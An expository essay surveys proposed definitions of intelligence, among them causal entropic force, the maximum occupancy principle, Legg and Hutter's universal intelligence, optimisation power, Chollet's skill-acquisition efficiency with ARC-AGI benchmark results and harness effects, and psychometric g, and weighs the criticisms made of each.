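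Empowerment measures only the variety that the agent's own actions produce, whereas causal path entropy measures how varied the whole system's future is, whatever the source of that variety. Causal path entropy has no term for actions and includes the agent only as part of the system.

The difference is clearest in a deterministic world, where every action does exactly what the agent expects. The agent has the most control there, but the causal entropic force is zero.

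A slot machine is at the other extreme. If it has three reels with ten equally likely symbols on each, a pull has 1,000 possible outcomes, or nearly 10 bits of variety. The player can only pull or not pull, so she has at most 1 bit of control. A corridor with ten doors to different rooms gives her 3.32 bits of control. If she picks a door at random, her future also has 3.32 bits of variety, so a measure of variety ranks the corridor far below the slot machine.

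This problem doesn't show up in the four simulations because the heat bath randomly pushes only the objects that the causal entropic force acts on. All the variation among possible futures therefore starts with a push on the "animal", much as if it had chosen its moves at random. A source of noise elsewhere in the box would have made the test harder.

### Does the force exist?

In a *Comment* on the paper, the physicist Hilbert Kappen (2013) argues that the force in these examples should be zero. Kappen describes each step in the simulated systems as the result of ordinary mechanics plus a random kick drawn from a bell curve. When the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. If the kicks are equally variable everywhere, each step adds the same entropy wherever the system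 is, and the total is the same from every starting state. The entropy then has no slope, so there is no force.

The derivation is sound for a system in open space. Wissner-Gross and Freer would not dispute it for a free particle, since they also say that the force vanishes when the dynamics are the same everywhere. But their systems have boundaries, and any path that leaves the allowed region has zero probability. Whether this answers Kappen's objection depends on what happens to a path that meets a wall.

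A small example shows why. A particle moves left or right by coin toss along a line of cells with a wall at the left end. The table gives the number of possible two-step paths under two rules. Under the first rule, the computer discards any path that hits the wall and treats the rest as equally likely. Under the second, a particle that hits the wall bounces back into the cell it came from.

| Starting cell | Paths that hit the wall discarded | Particle bounces |
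|---|---|---|
| Beside the wall | 2 paths (1 bit) | 4 paths (2 bits) |
| One cell away | 3 paths (1.58 bits) | 4 paths (2 bits) |
| Two cells away | 4 paths (2 bits) | 4 paths (2 bits) |

If the simulation discards paths that hit the wall, entropy rises with distance from the wall and the particle is pushed towards the middle. If the particle bounces off the wall instead, entropy is the same everywhere, so there is no entropic force, as Kappen argues.

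Kappen accepts that walls which absorb the particle could produce a force, but says that all the paper's examples have elastic walls, which objects bounce off. The paper's main text does not mention elastic collisions. Its statement about paths outside the region is consistent with both kinds of wall, because neither lets a path get outside. So the bounded region answers the objection only if the calculation discards the futures that hit a wall. In that case, the particle moves to the centre because the modellers deleted futures near the edges, and Kappen says the behaviour would come entirely from the walls.

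He allows one other possible explanation. If the entropy covers only some of the moving parts, the step-by-step sum no longer holds. This might explain the two disk puzzles, but he does not think it explains the particle or the pole. He adds that if time is continuous, path entropy becomes infinite, and the calculation needs a second set of dynamics for comparison, which the paper doesn't specify.

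This is a serious problem for the claim to have found a physical principle. It matters less to anyone who only wants a rule for programming an agent, because a programmer can decide that a possible future ends when the agent hits a wall.

### "A television set that walks your dog"

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the idea in the New Yorker article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013). They called the physics "make-believe" because real carts do not balance poles unaided, and a particle of gas in a real box is equally likely to be anywhere in it.

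Their larger complaint was that no single principle can cover such different tasks. They wrote that an algorithm that is good at chess won't help with parsing sentences. They also thought that the examples were handpicked. An ape offered a grape or a cucumber takes the grape, rather than waiting forever to keep both options open. They argued that to fit such cases, the theory has to redefine what counts as an option each time. Getting the right behaviour depends on how somebody sets up the simulation, and there was no general method for doing that with real data.

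The science writer Philip Ball first defended the paper, then qualified his defence in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013). He still rejected the charge that its physics was made up, since physicists often learn by asking what would happen if a system followed some other rule. But he had since watched a promotional video for Entropica, the company Wissner-Gross had started, and found it "rather over the top". According to the video, the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball wondered whether it had made any money or had just done well in a simple simulation of a market. He still thought the paper itself was sober and modest.

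Ball also quotes a reply from Davis, who attributed much of the disagreement to differences between the two disciplines. A physicist may be pleased that one short equation produces something like elementary intelligence, but Davis and Marcus cared very little about short equations and wanted a theory that explained or computed more than existing ones did.

Ball is right about the "make-believe" charge, because a rule for choosing actions can be useful even if no lifeless object follows it. The argument from chess and sentences is weaker now that large language models trained by one general method can handle language, mathematics and programming, though nobody trains them to maximise causal path entropy. The objection about set-up is the strongest of the three, and the four simulations support it. In each one, the modellers decided what could move, what counted towards the entropy and how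 far ahead to look, and those decisions largely determined what the system did.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Other researchers kept using the measure. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies it to groups by making every future path equally likely. If three of four future paths lie behind door A and one behind door B, each member takes door A with probability 3/4. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) cites work in which populations of agents that maximise their causal path entropy settle into spatial patterns.

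A more developed relative is the *maximum occupancy principle* of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. On this principle an agent's goal is to do and visit as many different things as it can, and food or money is only a means to keep going. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this as turning the usual picture upside down, since curiosity is normally supposed to serve reward. The agent chooses its policy $\pi$ to maximise

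$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

The first entropy measures the variety of the agent's actions $A$ in state $s_t$. The second measures the variety of next states $S'$ once the agent has acted. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, replaces a fixed horizon by making later steps count for less.

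Separating the two entropies addresses the slot machine problem because when $\beta$ is zero, as in most of the experiments, the agent gets no reward for noise in the world. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made $\beta$ positive and added a room where the agent moved at random whichever action it chose, the agent was drawn to that room. An agent that looked further ahead spent less time there because it couldn't reliably get food.

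The agent gets no reward for staying alive. A dead agent can do only one thing for ever, so death has a value of zero, and the agent avoids it because it would lose the variety of actions it has while alive. The best policy (with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and predictable results) takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V}$, where $V$ is the value of the state that the action leads to. For a robot on a ledge that can only stand still or step off, with $\gamma = 0.99$, this implies that it steps off about one time in 30. If it has nine safe actions instead of one, it practically never does. How strongly the agent avoids death therefore depends on how much there is to do, which isn't true of most animals.

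In richer settings the behaviour is much more lifelike. In one experiment the agent lived in four connected rooms with food in the corners and used energy at every step. It toured all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and went straight to food when it had little. An agent rewarded for eating mostly stayed near one food source, and one that moved at random starved before it had explored much. In another experiment, a simulated mouse lured a cat round an obstacle to leave the food unguarded, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time.

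The researchers also describe "a basic form of altruism". An agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. When the pet's movements counted as much as the agent's own actions, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. "Altruism" is a generous description, because the pet is a source of noise, like the random room, and the agent would do the same for a ball that bounced unpredictably.

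Empowerment agents were much more predictable than occupancy agents. In the four rooms, one that looked five steps ahead went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With a cart and pole, the empowerment agent held the pole near upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that agents driven by causal path entropy also tend to settle in one kind of state. But the occupancy agent maximises variety, so behaving in more varied ways doesn't make it more intelligent than the empowerment agent.

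*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see everything. The test world is a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only by going there. The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. An agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred outcomes and reduce their uncertainty, made 3.8 trips per thousand steps when its settings gave it a similar lifespan. The empowerment agent stayed near one source, but this comparison is not quite fair because the corners are eight moves apart and it looked only five moves ahead. A horizon of ten would have taken too much computation.

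The principle is easier to apply than causal path entropy and more explicit about where variety comes from. It still relies on a designer to decide which actions exist and what counts as dying. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that energy levels and fatal states are critical for producing interesting behaviour. They cite supporting examples from animals, such as male songbirds, whose songs vary more when they sing alone than when they court a female. That fits an agent that varies its behaviour when the risk is low, but it would also fit a bird that practises alone and performs its best version for an audience.

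### Work per unit of information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, also bases intelligence on physics, but defines it as the amount of goal-directed work a system does per nat of information it processes irreversibly, rather than by counting possible futures. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and processing is irreversible if it destroys distinctions, as erasing a memory does. To calculate the work, Fagan takes the physical change the system causes, subtracts what would have happened if it had stayed passive, and keeps the part that serves the goal.

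This makes intelligence a kind of efficiency, and it requires a goal. Wissner-Gross was proud that his account did not need one. A system that keeps every option open but never uses one does no work towards a goal, so it would score zero.

Fagan's measure still depends on an agent's position. One of his examples of a small intervention with large effects is flipping a single bit that triggers a large automated action. Two engineers might reason identically and each press a button to achieve their goal. If one button turns on a lamp and the other opens a dam, the second engineer does far more work with the same amount of information, so she scores much higher for intelligence because of what somebody else connected to her button.

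## Definitions from AI research: success across environments and efficiency of learning

Position decides the score for Fagan's two engineers. One way to prevent this is to test every agent in the same large collection of environments and measure its overall performance. Legg and Hutter (2007) built a definition of machine intelligence on that idea in *Universal Intelligence*.

Legg and Hutter start from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. They quote ten, beginning with one from Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and identify their common features. The definitions describe an individual dealing with an environment. They tie intelligence to success, which implies a goal, but don't specify the goal. They also stress learning and adapting, which would be unnecessary if the individual already knew what was coming. Legg and Hutter summarize these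 features by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter picked those ten because they thought the ten took a similar view, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. They also discuss other definitions, including a statement by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the *effect* of abilities like these, so a machine can count as intelligent even if it succeeds through some ability that people lack.

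### The formula for universal intelligence

The formal version uses the same perception-action loop as the courier in her town. Each response from the environment includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. People train dogs this way, because a dog that can't understand a description of a trick can still work out what earns it a treat.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

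The *universal intelligence* of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

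The set $E$ is infinite, so its members can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, the correct answer to an intelligence test question that shows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complex polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects the world to be simple will do well on average under this weighting.

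An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which may differ from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a very intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent would succeed in it even though none could predict it.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to count reward over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another averages 0.2 for 80 steps as it explores and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 steps the second is ahead. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, which sets an effective horizon. But any fixed horizon is too short for some task (looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess), and they wanted a definition without an adjustable setting. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward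 can never exceed 1. This builds the preference for early or late reward into each environment, whereas empowerment and causal path entropy both need somebody to choose a horizon.

### A calculation with two environments

Suppose only two environments exist, a simple one with a complexity of 2 bits and a complex one with 5 bits. (Real environments need much longer programs.) Agent A does very well in the simple environment and badly in the complex one. Agent B is mediocre in the simple one and perfect in the complex one.

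| Environment | Weight | A earns | B earns | Adds to A's score | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Complex | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | | 0.228 | 0.156 |

A ranks as more intelligent because the simple environment counts eight times as much. With equal weights, B would rank higher, with a total of 1.5 to A's 1.0. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the definition's breadth but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

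### Which agents score well

Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents and place one that acts at random near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which is just one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeating the best one.

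The crude learner still misses easy rewards. One environment rewards an agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, which takes some memory to discover. In another, modeled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom always earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing but lets the agent slide down for a much larger one. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom, but one that looks two steps ahead will climb. Adding memory or foresight raises an agent's score, as it should.

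AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top. It is a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every environment that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

The definition handles an agent's position better than empowerment does. The formula's only input is the agent's policy, and everything else belongs to the environments, which are the same for everyone. If the courier gets a van, her environment changes but her score doesn't. Two agents in the same place with the same body can have very different scores if one chooses badly. Critics still argue that a score for success at goals of every kind is a score for power.

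Legg and Hutter are unsure how a person would score on their formula. Much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the human senses, so in environments made of arbitrary symbols a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. This uncertainty is awkward because if ordinary people scored below a fairly simple program, most readers would conclude that the formula measures something other than intelligence.

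### Why nobody can compute it

No program can compute the complexity $K$ of every environment. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require testing all the shorter candidates, but some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. So no computer, however powerful, can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, a property nobody can check completely. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. The history of AI benchmarks supports this argument, since developers build systems for whatever test is popular. But a definition that only guides the design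 of tests fails Carnap's criterion of exactness in practice, because two people who disagree about a machine have no measurement to consult.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to estimate agents' universal intelligence by generating environments from random programs, running the agents in a sample of them and averaging the results. The estimate depends on the programming language and on how long each program may run.

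### Optimisation power and the cost of success

The formula also leaves out the resources an agent uses to succeed. An agent that finds a good move by examining billions of positions gets the same score as one that sees it at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, addressed this problem in two essays from 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power* and *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*.

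Optimisation power is how small a target an agent hits. It depends on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved:

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2(\text{share of outcomes at least as good})$$

If half of all possible outcomes would have been at least as good, the agent gets 1 bit. If its outcome is in the best 1/1,024, it gets 10 bits, because halving the possibilities ten times leaves that share. For example, a burglar gets 10 bits for opening a safe when only one of its 1,024 settings works. Calculating these bits requires ranking outcomes from better to worse, which calculating empowerment does not.

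A single outcome can be due to luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes every time, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, and so do better on that one outcome. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, and they avoid the problem by using expected rewards over many environments.

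Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimisation power by defining intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a person can watch both and learn to build either. "Efficient" excludes success by brute force. In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed the definition as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

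The division makes sense for comparing two agents at the same task. One burglar tries the settings one after another and needs 512.5 tries on average, while another listens to the lock and needs 20.

| Method | Settings | Average tries | Bits achieved | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying them in turn | 1,024 | 512.5 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Listening to the lock | 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Trying them in turn | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

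Both burglars open the safe, and the ratio shows which one did so cleverly. It also stops a rich agent from scoring highly just because it can afford more attempts, which helps anyone who wants to distinguish intelligence from position.

The bottom row shows that the ratio favors easy targets when it is used to compare different tasks. Blind trial on a lock with two settings scores higher than skilled listening on a lock with 1,024, because each extra bit doubles the work of a blind search. The ratio also needs a unit for the resources used. The listener used fewer tries but may have taken longer over each one, and a third burglar might have paid a locksmith. Time, money, energy and computation can each produce a different ranking, and neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser said how to convert between them.

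### Skill that money can buy

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, was also concerned with efficiency, but in the use of knowledge and practice. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like, either by building in what they know about the task or by training the system on enormous numbers of examples. A high score may therefore be little evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

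People tend to overlook the difference between skill and the ability to learn because the two go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and somebody who learned chess well could probably have learned many other things. A chess program, however, may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet thinks people who call such a program intelligent are confusing the process of intelligence, which took place in the programmers' heads, with its product. This explains the old joke that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". People who stop calling chess a sign of intelligence once a program wins at it aren't necessarily changing their standard, because they had taken skill at chess as evidence of an ability to learn, and the program's skill wasn't evidence of that.

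Legg and Hutter noticed much the same issue. They quote the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. They conclude that intelligence is adapting as quickly as the problem allows. But their formula doesn't account for where an agent's success comes from. Giving an agent a built-in list of the best policies for the thousand simplest environments would raise its universal intelligence. On Chollet's account, the same list would count against the agent, because it did not have to learn those policies.

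### The ratio of difficulty to preparation

Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. In simplified form, his measure is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are how much of the solution the system contained before it encountered the task. *Experience* is how much relevant information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the situations it is tested on differ from those it practised on. If the test repeats the practice tasks, the difficulty is close to zero and passing is no evidence of intelligence. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and adds up the results of different courses of training.

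Suppose three systems reach the same standard at a card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2. The second has the same priors but needs experience of 0.7, so it scores 1. The third has most of the strategy built in, with priors of 0.7, and needs experience of only 0.1, so it also scores 1. Someone who watched only the games, or only the speed of learning, would rate the third system too highly.

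The definition fits how people talk about children. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that people more readily call a child "gifted" for learning fast than for knowing many facts. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

That doubt is reasonable, because a woman who loses the ability to form lasting memories may still be able to plan a route or find the flaw in an argument. Her friends wouldn't say that she had lost all her intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) deals with such cases by distinguishing the stock of useful structure a system has from the flow, which is how much it gains for each unit of energy it dissipates while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning has a flow of zero, but it keeps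 its stock, so it still has some intelligence. This describes the woman's case better, but it brings back part of what Chollet wanted to remove, since a system that learns inefficiently can still build up a large stock with enough training.

The main difficulty with Chollet's ratio is measuring its terms. He defines priors and experience using the same kind of program length that Legg and Hutter use for complexity, so priors and experience can't be computed exactly either. Even a rough estimate is hard, because nobody can say how much of the solution to a new puzzle is already present in a human brain after millions of years of evolution, or in a language model trained on much of the internet.

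### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed processing capacity, must respond in real time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for.

A program that sorts lists is not intelligent by Wang's definition, because it has a complete method for its only task, enough time to run it, and nothing to learn. AIXI, the most intelligent agent by Legg and Hutter's definition, is not intelligent by Wang's either, because it has unlimited computation and so never has to choose which computations to run. I expect most people to agree with Wang about the sorting program and to be unsure about AIXI.

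An intelligent system, in Wang's sense, makes good use of what it knows in the time it has. It can still be wrong, because its knowledge and time are limited, so the player who said yes to the thirteenth note did nothing stupid. People judge one another's thinking in much the same way. The definition separates systems that adapt under pressure from systems that don't, but it gives no agreed way to tell which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent.

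### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task, so memorising old ones should help little. Because priors are hard to measure, the tasks draw only on knowledge that nearly everybody picks up in early childhood, such as counting and the idea of an object. Knowing more than this should give a solver little advantage.

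People find the puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and each task in the harder ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two ordinary members of the public. Machines did badly for years, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 with six attempts per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At OpenAI's request, the foundation also tested o3 with 1,024 attempts per task, which took 172 times as much computation.

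The current version, introduced in March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. So the test does measure one part of Chollet's ratio, the experience a player needs within the game.

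Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

On the same list, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap gives some support to the concern in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

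### Two scores for one model

A language model needs a *harness* to play a game. This software shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it sees of its earlier work. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

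| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The November list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, which fits the adapter runs, so the list's figures shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

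Other results show the same dependence. In July, OpenAI complained about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI then raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping its reasoning and condensing old material. Zeng and colleagues used a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and plan with it. They report about 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing the models. ARC Prize has not verified that figure, and it is somewhat inflated because the team reran the games with weaker scores using a stronger model and kept the better score.

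ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and expects a future artificial general intelligence to cope with it. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which we wouldn't count as outside help.

Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action. The same model in two harnesses follows two different rules, so there are two agents, each with its own score. Neither score belongs to the model alone, and scoring a mind alone requires deciding where the mind ends. That is clear for a courier, whose memory is part of her mind and whose van is part of her position. Astra's stored reasoning is harder to classify because it works like memory,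 but an engineer can switch it off without changing the model.

### The preparation that the test doesn't count

Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. By this measure, it learns new games more efficiently than people do, although the test was designed to show the opposite.

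Whether it is more efficient in Chollet's sense depends on the knowledge and training it brought to the games, but the test counts only what a player does inside a game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. This pattern would be expected if some of its skill came from earlier training on similar puzzles, but it rests on a few games and is not direct evidence about Astra.

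Measured efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. At electricity prices, the energy a tester's brain used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra is more efficient than people in actions but far less efficient in energy. Chollet's ratio would also require a measure of what Astra had learned in training, which nobody has.

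## Definitions from psychology: general ability and its rivals

Psychologists have never agreed on what their intelligence tests measure. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers to define intelligence. Lewis Terman said that people are intelligent to the extent that they can think abstractly. Edward Thorndike defined intelligence as the power to respond well, judged by truth or fact. Herbert Woodrow called it the capacity to acquire capacity, a definition that Legg and Hutter quote.

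In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and offered it only as a starting point until further research allowed a wider one, though people still repeat the line as a joke about psychology. People who took a test twice got nearly the same score, and those who did well on one test tended to do well on others. The tests therefore measured something stable, even if nobody could yet say what it was.

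Boring also likened intelligence to "power", but in the physicist's sense of the amount of work done in a given time. People with less of it can do the same work but take longer. Some competent army surgeons scored low on the army's tests, and Boring supposed that they had taken longer to learn their trade. A slow learner may therefore eventually be able to do everything a quick one can, so Boring's kind of power is not the ability to bring about outcomes.

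In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts for a definition of intelligence and got two dozen different ones. In *Intelligence*, a report for the American Psychological Association, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues (1996) saw no "cause for dismay" in this disagreement, because scientists rarely agree on definitions before they start work. Sternberg is less hopeful, and in 2024 he compared the search for a single definition to the quest for the Holy Grail, according to Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible* (2024).

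The definitions overlap more than the count suggests. Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994), the statement with 52 signatories that Legg and Hutter discuss, describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, understanding and learning. Neisser and colleagues also list reasoning, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience, along with adapting to the environment and overcoming obstacles "by taking thought".

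The two documents differ on whether this is one ability. Gottfredson wrote that different intelligence tests all measure the same intelligence and measure it well, whereas Neisser and colleagues left room for several kinds. She had invited 131 academics to sign her text but didn't let them revise it. Of the 48 who replied and declined, only four said it was because they rejected the idea of general intelligence.

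### How g is found

The case for a single ability starts with correlations between test scores. Suppose several hundred people take four short tests. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a person's score on one predicts their score on the other exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help at all. The figures in this table are invented but typical.

| | Number series | Vocabulary | Mental rotation | Digit span |
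|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively. People who know a lot of words also tend to be better at rotating shapes in their heads and repeating strings of digits, though these tasks seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports that the average correlation in real data is about 0.45 to 0.50.

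*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a few unobserved variables that would account for such a table. Charles Spearman, who discovered the positive manifold in 1904, tried to do it with only one, which he called *g*. Each test has a *loading*, its correlation with g. If g is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests are then enough to work out a loading. For number series,

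$$\text{loading}^2 = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64$$

so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for mental rotation and 0.5 for digit span. These four numbers reproduce the whole table. For example, mental rotation and digit span should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and they do.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance (the differences in people's scores) on that test that is associated with g. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of 43.5%. Gignac and Szodorai report 35% to 50% for real sets of tests. The rest of the variance comes from abilities that matter only for some tests and from measurement error.

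In real tables, vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, so one factor can't explain all the correlations. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed several independent abilities instead of g. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, recount that these abilities turned out to correlate with one another, so psychologists restored a general factor above them.

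Kovacs and Conway point out that when every correlation between tests is positive, it is mathematically certain that a general factor, g, exists and correlates positively with every test. Finding g is therefore not a further discovery beyond the positive correlations. The factor also depends on differences between people, so the last survivor of a meteor strike could still reason and remember but would not have a g.

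### Four explanations of the same table

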